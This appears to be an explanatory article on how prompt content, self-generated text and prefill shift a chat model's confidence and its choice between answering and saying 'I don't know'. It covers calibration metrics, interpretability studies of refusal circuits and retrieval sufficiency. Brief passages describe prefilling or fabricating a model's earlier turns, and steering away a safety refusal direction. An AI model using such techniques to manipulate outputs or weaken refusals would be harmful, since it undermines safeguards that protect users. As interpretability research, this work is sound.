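# How context changes a chat model's confidence in its answers

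## What is a chat model's confidence, and how can context change it?

A chat model is a large language model trained to reply to messages. When asked a factual question, it may give a definite answer, hedge ("probably 1890"), or say that it doesn't know. Its response depends partly on its training, since a model cannot recall what it never learned. The rest depends on text already in the conversation: the user's documents and instructions, the model's own earlier replies, and sometimes words that someone else has written in the model's name.

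Confidence here means an estimate of the probability that a particular answer is correct. People use it to decide whether to trust an answer or check it, and automated systems use it to decide when to hand a question to a human. Some researchers distinguish confidence, which applies to a question and one particular answer, from uncertainty, which applies to the question regardless of the answer. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2024) describe this distinction in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* but treat the two as mostly interchangeable.

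### A chat as one sequence of tokens

A chat model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that it reads and writes. Software called a chat template joins the messages into this sequence and marks where each turn begins and ends. The system prompt, if there is one, comes first and gives standing instructions from whoever runs the service. The user's and model's turns follow in order, and a final marker opens a new turn for the model. Without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers.

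That odd failure makes sense given how the model is trained. It first learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which only continues the text it is given. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with a question about Germany. A second stage, instruction fine-tuning, trains it on conversations in the template's format. According to the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, this stage uses the same objective as the first on different data, but trainers commonly leave the user's tokens out of the objective so that the model learns to predict replies and not questions.

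To produce a reply, the model turns the whole sequence into numbers, passes them through its layers and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the sequence and starts again. The context for each token is all the text that comes before it.

Every earlier word enters this calculation, so any of them can change the result. The model also has no memory of the conversation apart from the transcript. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked a model a question, recorded its confidence, and then asked again with the first answer either visible in the transcript or replaced by "xx". This wouldn't work with human subjects, because they would remember having answered.

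### Who writes the context

Much of the context comes from the user. Suppose a user asks when the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland, opened, and adds, "I have a commemorative medal here and it's dated 1890." The model replies, "It opened in 1890." The medal is evidence, so a firmer answer is reasonable. If the user had instead added, "Just give me the year, no waffling", the reply might have been equally firm, even though that request gives no evidence about when the bridge opened.

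Some of the context comes from the model itself and is called self-generated context. For example, a user asks the bare question, the model answers "1890", and the user replies, "Are you sure?" The context now includes the model's own answer along with the question and the user's doubt. The RLHF Book has a similar example, in which the model has said that a human can eat six helicopters in one sitting and the user asks whether it is sure. Reasoning that a model writes out before it answers is also self-generated context, and the answer depends on it.

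The third source, prefill, is harder to notice. A program that calls a model can write text into the model's own turn, and the model then continues that text or reads it back as something it wrote earlier. In an example from Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for the interface to its Claude models, a user asks for the Greek name for the sun and gives three options, labelled A to C. The program then starts the model's turn with "The best answer is (". A letter is the natural next token after the open bracket, and "I don't know" would hardly fit.

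Some models no longer accept that kind of prefill. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, returns an error when a caller tries it. Callers can use the other kind, a complete earlier turn, because Anthropic's interface lets them supply the previous turns of a conversation, including the model's. A caller can therefore include an answer that the model never gave.

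### From scores to an answer

The step from scores to probabilities shows how a few words of context can tip a model from silence into an answer. The scores go by the name of logits, and the function that converts them is the softmax. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

An invented model has only two possible replies, to answer or to abstain. After some question, the score for answering is 2 and for abstaining is 3. Since e² is 7.39 and e³ is 20.09, the probability that the model answers is 7.39 / (7.39 + 20.09), or 27%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 13 would give the same probability.

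Now the user adds a sentence that shifts the difference by 2 in favour of answering. If the sentence raises the score for answering from 2 to 4, the probability of answering becomes 54.60 / (54.60 + 20.09), or 0.73. If it lowers the score for abstaining from 3 to 1, the probability is also 0.73. Someone who sees only the probability can't tell whether the answer gained support or the model only lost a reason to abstain.

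The same 2-point shift has much less effect at the extremes. A model that starts 4 points short of answering goes from 2% to 12%, and one that starts 3 points over goes from 95% to 99%. Context can change behaviour most when the two replies start out close in probability.

Real models are more complicated than this invented one. A vocabulary holds many thousands of tokens, an answer and an abstention can each be worded in many ways, and the first word of a reply may belong to either, so a single score for "answering" summarizes many smaller ones. The percentages also assume that the model samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Many experimenters instead have it take the most probable token every time, in which case the invented model would always abstain without the extra sentence and always answer with it.

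### Three ways to measure confidence

The first measure is log-probability confidence, which researchers compute from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, usually stored as logarithms. This is easy for multiple-choice questions: Kumaran and colleagues have the model write "My answer is:" and read off the probabilities of the option letters that could follow. Free-text answers run over several tokens, and multiplying the probabilities would penalise long answers, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.6. Kim and Kang stress that the result depends on the text before the answer. Each token's probability depends on what precedes it, so a log-probability confidence applies only to the prompt used to measure it.

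The probability of an answer can also understate a model's knowledge when a question has several correct answers, because the probability divides among them. A model with excellent knowledge of the Nordic countries might give each of them a modest probability when someone asks it to name one. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies this problem.

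The second measure is agreement among repeated samples. Researchers ask the same question several times with random sampling and count how often the same answer comes back. If seven out of ten runs give 1890, the confidence in 1890 is 0.7. According to *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), a confident model should give stable answers, though stable answers can be wrong, since a model that has learned a false date will keep repeating it. Researchers also have to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

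The third is verbal confidence, the figure or phrase that a model gives when asked how sure it is. Kim and Kang prompt the model for a best guess and a probability between 0 and 1; other researchers use a scale from 0 to 100 or a set of labels. Verbal confidence has the large practical advantage of not requiring access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not expose. But the model generates the figure as text, predicting "0.9" the same way it predicts any other token, from a context that usually already includes the answer. Kumaran (2026) found in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that verbal confidence and log-probability confidence can differ.

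Some methods combine the three. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that starts after the model has written "0." to begin its stated confidence. The researchers then use the probabilities of all ten digits that could come next, rather than only the digit the model picks. Each digit stands for the middle of its interval, so 8 counts as 0.85. If the model puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 9, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.89. The paper also describes a method that takes the majority answer over several runs (four in most cases) and averages the stated confidence of the runs that gave that answer.

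### Committing and abstaining

None of these numbers determines whether the model will commit, which means giving a definite answer, or abstain, which means declining, usually with "I don't know". Under a simple rule, the model abstains if its confidence falls below some threshold. With a confidence of 0.6, it commits if the threshold is 0.5 and abstains if the threshold is 0.8. An instruction such as "answer only if you are certain" could thus change the behaviour by raising the threshold, without changing how likely the model rates its answer to be right. Kumaran measures confidence separately from the decision to abstain. The model first answers and rates its confidence, with no mention of abstaining, and only afterwards has to choose between showing the answer to a user and replacing it with "I don't know".

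A model may also abstain for reasons other than low confidence. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives two, which are that the question may have no answer and that answering it may conflict with human values. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may know how to do it, so we can't infer its confidence from this kind of refusal.

The boundary between the two acts is blurry in practice. Wen and colleagues treat abstention as a spectrum and count a reply that disclaims knowledge and then offers a guess as partial abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models abstain when they should, uses a second model to classify the replies. Its instructions count "I am not sure" as abstention, as well as a reply that points out a flaw in the question, but not a direct answer without sufficient caveats. A hedge like "probably 1890" could count as abstention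 or not, depending on the grader. Abstention rates from two studies are comparable only if both studies drew the line in about the same place.

### Calibration, and telling right from wrong

A confidence score can be good in two quite different respects. One is calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8: if the model is calibrated, 80 of them should be correct. To measure calibration on real data, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

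$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here B_m is the set of answers in bin m and n is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right (0.80). It gives another 40 at a confidence of 0.6 and gets 26 right (0.65). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

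The formula ignores the direction of the gaps. This model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, and the ECE counts both as error. Keeping the signs gives 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04, which is mean confidence (0.78) minus accuracy (0.74). Kumaran and colleagues use a signed score for a related purpose, to find out whether a model ends up too sure or too doubtful.

The other respect is discrimination, whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that attached 0.74 to every answer in the example would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, three correct answers might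 have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer has higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

Kumaran also computes an AUROC in which the positive cases are the answers the model later commits to, whether or not they are correct. This AUROC measures how well confidence predicts the model's behaviour.

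AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all five leaves it at 0.83, though the ECE may change a great deal. Researchers use this property to correct calibration afterwards with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant before the softmax. Kumaran and colleagues chose a constant of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's open models. With that constant, an option whose logit is 1 point higher than its only rival's has a probability of 0.58 instead of 0.73.

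### When a rise in confidence is warranted

Context should change a model's confidence when it contains evidence, and sometimes the correct change can be calculated. In an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, a model chooses between two options, then receives a second model's choice and accuracy rate. Bayes' rule gives the correct update. If the first model's confidence in its choice is 0.7, and a second model that is right 70% of the time picks the other option, the first model's confidence should drop to 0.5. If the second model agrees, that confidence should rise to about 0.84.

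Ordinary conversations do not come with reliability figures, so a cruder test is to compare a model's confidence with its accuracy before and after text is added. The unwarranted shift is the change in mean confidence minus the change in accuracy. Suppose researchers ask a model the same questions twice, adding some text the second time. Mean confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.88 and accuracy from 0.62 to 0.65. Confidence rose by 0.18 and accuracy by only 0.03, so the unwarranted shift is 0.15. The model was overconfident by 0.08 without the added text and by 0.23 with it.

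The figure can be negative, for instance when an objection from the user lowers confidence without changing accuracy. It can also be positive with no change in confidence, if the added text misleads the model and accuracy falls. A positive shift does not always make calibration worse. Suppose a model's accuracy stays at 0.62 while added text raises its confidence from 0.50 to 0.60 for no good reason. The shift is 0.10, but confidence is now closer to accuracy. This improvement is luck, and the same text would worsen calibration in a model whose confidence already matched or exceeded its accuracy.

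Some experiments hold the answers fixed and vary only the text around them. Accuracy then cannot change, so the whole change in mean confidence counts as unwarranted. This applies even when the added text is good evidence, because good evidence should raise confidence in the right answers and lower it in the wrong ones. Suppose 62 of 100 answers are right, and a calibrated model's mean confidence in the 100 answers is 0.62. Perfect evidence would move its confidence to 1 for the 62 right answers and to 0 for the 38 wrong ones. The mean would still be 0.62, and the AUROC would rise to 1.

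## What inside the model decides between answering and saying "I don't know"?

The invented model above had one score for answering and one for abstaining. A real model computes those scores through many layers of arithmetic, and researchers have been tracing which parts of that arithmetic favour an answer and which favour "I don't know". They have found at least two influences on the choice: whether the model recognises the name in the question, and how much probability it gives its best answer. The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025.

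### Features and steering

As a model reads, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, the list has 2,560 entries. A single number rarely means much by itself because the model uses it for many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the activations as a sum of patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. To label a feature, researchers look at the passages where it is active. If it is active mostly on made-up or misspelt names, they might label it "unknown name". The label is an interpretation and may leave out much of what the feature does.

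A feature that is active whenever the model declines may cause the refusal or merely accompany it. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's pattern to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs on the same prompt. If the reply changes, the pattern has a causal effect. But the intervention may be much stronger than anything that occurs naturally, so a successful experiment doesn't prove that the feature determines whether the model declines in ordinary use.

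### A default that familiar names switch off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of this choice. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of it from 30 million features. For each prompt, they then graphed which features raised or lowered the activity of others as the model computed the next token.

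One of the paper's prompts concerns Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise. Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without a chat template, Haiku continued with "Pickleball". This is ordinary next-token prediction, since the name of a sport nearly always follows those words. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

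The graph for the start of that apology has two competing paths. In the first, the words about sport activate features that make the names of sports more probable. The second runs through a group of "can't answer" features, which are active in text where an assistant questions a user's premise or lacks the information to reply. Most of their activation here comes from the chat format. Features that respond to almost any exchange between a user and an assistant feed directly into them, so the chat template is enough to push the model towards declining. The name's tokens, along with a general feature for first names, also activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group further. The second path outweighs the first, and the reply begins "I apologize".

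If declining is the default, something must suppress it when the model answers. Lindsey and colleagues looked for this mechanism by asking Haiku the same question about Michael Jordan, the basketball player. Jordan's name activates features specific to him, which in turn activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

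Recognising Jordan's name gives the model access to facts about him, but the suppression carries no information about which sport he played. The suppression is like the drop from 3 to 1 in the invented model's score for abstaining.

A graph describes the approximate copy, so Lindsey and colleagues tested their account causally by steering Haiku itself. When they turned on the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned those features down in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the work, reports that turning down the "unknown name" or "can't answer" features also made Haiku claim that Batkin plays chess.

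Some of the experiments did not match the graph's predictions. Turning on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The interesting effects also required steering well above the features' natural strength, which Lindsey and colleagues interpret as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The circuit therefore exists in Haiku and can change its replies on these prompts, but nobody knows how often it determines whether Haiku answers ordinary questions.

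### When the name is familiar and the fact is not

When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gives "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Haiku declines when asked the same about Josh Batson, who is less famous and is one of the study's authors.

Batson's name did not activate the "known answer" features. Karpathy's name activated several of them, though more weakly than Jordan's had, and these features suppressed the "can't answer" group. When Lindsey and colleagues turned the "known answer" features down far enough, Haiku declined to answer the question about Karpathy too. When they turned the same features up for the question about Batson, Haiku invented an answer, and the effect grew as they turned the features up further.

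The error is possible because these features respond to the name rather than to the particular fact requested. A model trained on a lot of text about a subject can answer most questions about it, but text that makes a name familiar can still leave out the fact in question. For example, the Forth Bridge is famous, but hardly anyone recorded who catered its opening.

Suppressing the default moves probability from "I don't know" to other replies, mostly to whatever fits the question best. Karpathy is known for work on deep learning, so a celebrated deep-learning paper fits well. The model also gives the invented answer without an apology or a warning, because the name suppressed the features that would have produced one.

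Anthropic describes such misfires as cases where Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The Karpathy example is less extreme, because the model had learned enough about him to choose the right field, which makes its false answer harder to notice.

### Earlier work on recognising names

A few months before the Haiku study, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in smaller open models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Lindsey and colleagues present their circuit as confirming and extending this work. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues also counted refusals over sets of questions, while the Haiku study relies on a few closely examined prompts.

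To establish which names a model knew, the researchers asked it for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. Then they scored each feature by how well it separated known names from unknown ones. A feature active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones, for example, would score 0.8. They kept the features that did well on all four kinds of name, and the best of these were in the middle layers. The best "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma was active on "Michael Joordan", a film called *20 Angry Men* and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

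To test for a causal effect, Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of the smaller Gemma. It declined some without steering and almost all when they added the "unknown" feature. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the model's weights so that no layer could produce that feature's pattern, but only slightly when they added the "known" feature. Adding features thus pushed Gemma toward declining more easily than toward answering. Haiku showed the opposite imbalance, since activating the "known answer" features readily produced an invented answer, but activating the "unknown name" features failed to produce a refusal about Jordan. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama. The broad mechanism seems to recur across models, though its strength and its balance between answering and declining vary.

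Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before it was trained to reply to users, and the same features changed refusals in the chat model. Fine-tuning apparently linked "I don't know" to an existing recognition signal.

The "unknown" feature also affects whether the model can retrieve a fact. In Gemma, some attention heads in the later layers copy facts from the position of the name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the "unknown" feature to a known name reduced that attention. A name that looks unfamiliar may therefore both make a refusal more likely and keep the model from retrieving facts it has learned.

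The same features slightly affected the model's answers about its own knowledge. The smaller Gemma leaned towards "Yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew a given person or film, even for unknown names. Adding the "unknown" feature to known names weakened this tendency, and adding the "known" feature to unknown names strengthened it.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict wrong answers. Using only questions that an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model did answer, they compared each feature's activity just before right and wrong answers. The best feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active on sentences about undisclosed or uncertain matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. They did not steer the model with this feature, so the finding is only correlational, and the feature may predict errors without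 affecting the model's behavior.

### Confidence in a particular answer

A model that recognises the Forth Bridge may still be unsure whether to answer 1890 or 1891. Its confidence in one answer over the other then matters. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether this confidence controls abstention.

They used 1,000 factual questions with four options each. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and offers, among others, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". The experiment had four phases:

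- In Phase 1 the model had to choose one of the four options, and the researchers computed its log-probability confidence, corrected by temperature scaling.
- In Phase 2 it saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct option. In fact they all had one.
- In Phase 3 the researchers steered the model while it faced the five options.
- In Phase 4 the prompt told the model how confident it had to be before answering.

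Phases 1, 2 and 4 covered OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next 80B. Steering requires access to a model's activations, and the researchers steered only Gemma. They also tried Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on just 4% of the questions in Phase 2.

GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions in Phase 2, and its confidence in Phase 1 helped to predict which ones. Its probability of abstaining was about 12 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in confidence, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 0.77. Kumaran and colleagues also tested the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant text, and the question's wording and topic as predictors, but confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

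This part of the evidence is correlational, and GPT-4o's decisions to decline followed its confidence only roughly, less closely than the comparison with other predictors suggests. The model declined more than half the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, against 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its Phase 1 confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90, so a strict cut-off on that confidence would probably have removed far more of the errors.

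For the causal test, the researchers needed a direction in Gemma's activations that corresponds to confidence. They took a separate set of questions and computed a margin for each, which was Gemma's confidence in its best option minus its confidence in the option to abstain. From the questions that Gemma had answered correctly, they picked 25 with a large margin and 25 with a small one, balanced so that no option number dominated either group. They averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt within each group and subtracted one average from the other:

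$$\mathbf{v} = \mu_{\text{high}} - \mu_{\text{low}}, \qquad \mathbf{r}' = \mathbf{r} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

Here **r** is the activations at some layer, and **r′** is the same activations after steering. The researchers scaled **v** to 3% of the size of the activations and varied α from −2 to 2, so the vector they added was never more than 6% of that size. In the Gemma 2 experiments by Ferrando and colleagues, the added vector was about twice the size of the activations. Using only correct answers also meant that the direction could not simply reflect the difference between right and wrong answers.

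On 500 new questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the low-confidence push and 53.7% with the high-confidence push. Switching from the first push to the second therefore raised Gemma's right answers from about 20 to 50 per 100 questions and its wrong answers from about 14 to 43, although it had learned nothing new.

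Steering along this direction clearly changes whether the model answers or abstains. It is less certain that the direction represents confidence that an answer is correct. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstention option to the real options, and 26% to a change in how readily Gemma abstains at a given level of confidence. But Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option was the most probable. Moving probability away from that option is therefore almost the same thing as changing the decision. The margin used to derive the direction has a similar problem because it includes the abstention option. Still, the two groups of questions differed more in confidence in the chosen answer (0.64 against 0.29) than in confidence in abstaining (0.12 against 0.27), so the direction doesn't simply represent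 picking option 5, the abstention option. A direction taken from Phase 1, where Gemma couldn't abstain, would allow a cleaner test. The researchers used Phase 2 because, they argued, a steering direction should come from the setting in which it will be used.

Gemma's confidence also predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.62 for telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers tried to predict correctness directly from the activations just before the answer, the AUROC was 0.59. Any information about correctness that these activations held beyond Gemma's confidence did not help predict abstention. Gemma can therefore abstain in line with its confidence and still abstain on questions it would have answered correctly.

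The researchers collected verbal confidence in a separate step. In all four models, it helped predict abstention even after they controlled for log-probability confidence. This result is also a correlation, but in Phase 4 the researchers changed the instruction itself, and higher thresholds caused more abstention.

### Whether all refusals share one mechanism

A chat model's refusals can read much the same whether the cause is missing knowledge, an ambiguous question or a harmful request. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compares these cases inside Qwen3-4B and, for part of the work, Llama 3.2 3B.

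The researchers wrote pairs of questions that differ only in that one gives the model a reason to decline. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because there is more than one film with that title, and adding "2006" makes it clear. A question about who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist, is paired with one about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock is paired with one for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan. For each reason, the researchers took 64 pairs and subtracted the average activations on the answerable questions from the average on the others, which gave three abstention directions. Directions from unpaired questions had consistently weaker effects. Those questions came from separate datasets, so they also differed in style and topic.

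Steering along each direction changed whether the model abstained on the matching kind of question, mainly when applied in the middle layers. Random directions of the same size had no clear effect, so the result is causal and specific to these directions. In one example, Qwen confidently gave the wrong answer, "1940", to a vague question about a bill on the Pledge of Allegiance. With the ambiguity direction added, it asked which bill the user meant. Adding a direction also made the model decline some answerable questions.

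The directions also affected questions outside their own categories. Qwen was unsure who plays Susie Trenton, a made-up character, in the film *When We First Met*. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the safety direction, Qwen named an actress who does not exist, although the question was harmless. Steering along the safety or the missing-knowledge direction changed abstention for all three kinds of question. Steering along the ambiguity direction changed it for missing-knowledge questions but not for harmful requests.

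Itai and colleagues measured the overlap between directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the layers where steering worked best, the cosine was 0.19 between missing knowledge and safety, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. Random directions in Qwen typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the three kinds of refusal do share a small component, but they are otherwise largely separate.

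Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot explain why the safety direction affects ambiguous questions but the ambiguity direction does not affect harmful ones. Part of the reason may be that Qwen already declined every harmful request in the test. Harmful and harmless requests were also further apart in its activations than the other pairs. A push that moves an ambiguous question across the boundary could therefore leave a harmful request well short of it, just as a 2-point shift hardly affects a model that starts far from the boundary.

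The overlap between knowledge-based and safety-based refusals may vary between models and methods. According to Itai and colleagues, Son and colleagues (2026) found a dominant component common to both in three other models. Joad and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions for many kinds of refusal, yet steering along any of them had a similar effect on how often the model refused. Itai and colleagues tested their directions only on questions built the same way as those used to find the directions, and the model that graded the replies checked for abstention but not accuracy. They also point out that even with partial overlap, an intervention meant to stop a model from declining harmless factual questions may weaken its refusal of dangerous ones.

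## Do documents and details in the prompt make a model answer when it should not?

A familiar name can lead a model to answer a question about a fact it never learned. Documents in the prompt can do the same, but they can also supply the missing fact, in which case the model should answer. Whether a more confident answer is a mistake therefore depends on the text that led to it. That text may be irrelevant to the question, relevant but false, or relevant and true, and even relevant, true text may not contain the answer.

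### True documents, with and without the answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, added a component to language models of up to 52 billion parameters and trained it to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. They called its output P(IK), the probability that "I know". The training questions came without documents, yet P(IK) rose appropriately when the researchers supplied source material that addressed a trivia question, or a helpful hint for a maths problem. It also responded appropriately to incorrect and distracting hints. Because these were mostly base models and P(IK) came from an added component, the experiment doesn't show whether a chat model uses the same information when it chooses between an answer and "I don't know".

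Many AI services search for documents and add what they find to the prompt, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether such documents were relevant. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether they were sufficient, meaning that someone could draw a plausible, definite answer from them.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary by two of the study's authors, illustrates the difference between relevant and sufficient context with a question about the web's "Page Not Found" error. The question asks which famous laboratory had the room that supposedly gave the error its code, 404. A passage that places Room 404 at CERN is sufficient. A passage explaining that the error means a server can't find the requested page is true and highly relevant, but it is insufficient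 because it doesn't name a laboratory.

A context can be sufficient even if the answer in it is false. Joren and colleagues defined sufficiency this way so that a system could apply the definition to a new question without knowing the right answer. Contradictory documents count as insufficient unless they contain a way to resolve the conflict.

To apply the definition at scale, the researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and documents by hand and looked for a model that could reproduce the labels. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of them. The researchers then used it to label three larger sets of questions. FreshQA has 452 questions whose answers may change over time, with documents from hand-picked web pages, and 77.4% of the questions had sufficient context. Musique and HotpotQA have 500 questions each, which often require a model to combine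 several facts. Fewer than half of the Musique questions had sufficient context, even though the dataset supplies the documents.

The chat models in the study all date from 2024. The larger ones abstained less often when they had documents. The abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A drop like this isn't necessarily a fault. Gemini's 100% rate was on FreshQA, where a model often can't know the current answer without documents, and it should answer once it has the right page.

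The test of whether models answer when they shouldn't is what they do with insufficient documents. Joren and colleagues give exact rates for the 115 hand-labelled questions, of which 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not:

| Model | Sufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
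| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

The models did respond to the missing information, since each abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient context and on few of the others. They still gave many wrong answers, with Gemini 1.5 Pro wrong on 21 of the 52 questions and GPT-4o on 8. With so few questions, differences between the models are uncertain.

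This table doesn't include results for the same questions without documents, so it can't show how many of the errors the documents caused. The researchers report such a comparison for a smaller model, Mistral 7B, on the larger datasets. On Musique, adding documents cut its abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8%, raised its right answers from 6.6% to 28.8%, and slightly lowered its wrong answers, from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotpotQA, it abstained slightly more with documents, and its wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2%. Documents therefore helped Mistral overall, but these averages include questions with sufficient context and may hide harm on the rest.

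Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% wrongly with documents that lacked enough information to answer them. The two rates probably cover different questions, because the first appears to include questions for which the search found sufficient documents. Some of the increase may therefore be due to the second group having harder questions.

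Joren and colleagues suggest that any contextual information may increase a model's confidence. But they compared answers and abstentions, not confidence with and without documents. A lower threshold for answering would also explain their figures. Insufficient documents might also have the same effect on a model as a famous name, but they did not look inside the models to check.

### Answering selectively

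Making the system abstain whenever the documents are insufficient would discard many right answers. On the three larger datasets, the leading models were right on 35% to 62% of the questions whose context Gemini had labelled insufficient. Sometimes the model had already learned the answer in training, or the documents gave one missing step and the model supplied the rest. Some questions were yes-or-no, so a guess had a good chance of being right. Some of the labels were also wrong.

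Joren and colleagues decided when to withhold an answer by combining the model's confidence with a label for whether the documents were sufficient to answer the question. To measure confidence in open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct. For commercial models, where so many calls would be expensive, they asked once for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. A separate grading model, FLAMe, labeled the documents as sufficient or not. A logistic regression, which is a simple formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, then used both signals to estimate how likely the answer was to be wrong, and the system withheld answers when that risk was too high.

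Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 56 right, so its coverage is 0.80 and its selective accuracy is 0.70. With a stricter threshold, it answers 60 and gets 48 right, so its coverage falls to 0.60 and its selective accuracy rises to 0.80. It now gives 12 fewer wrong answers, but also 8 fewer right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the use, and the operator can move the threshold without retraining the model.

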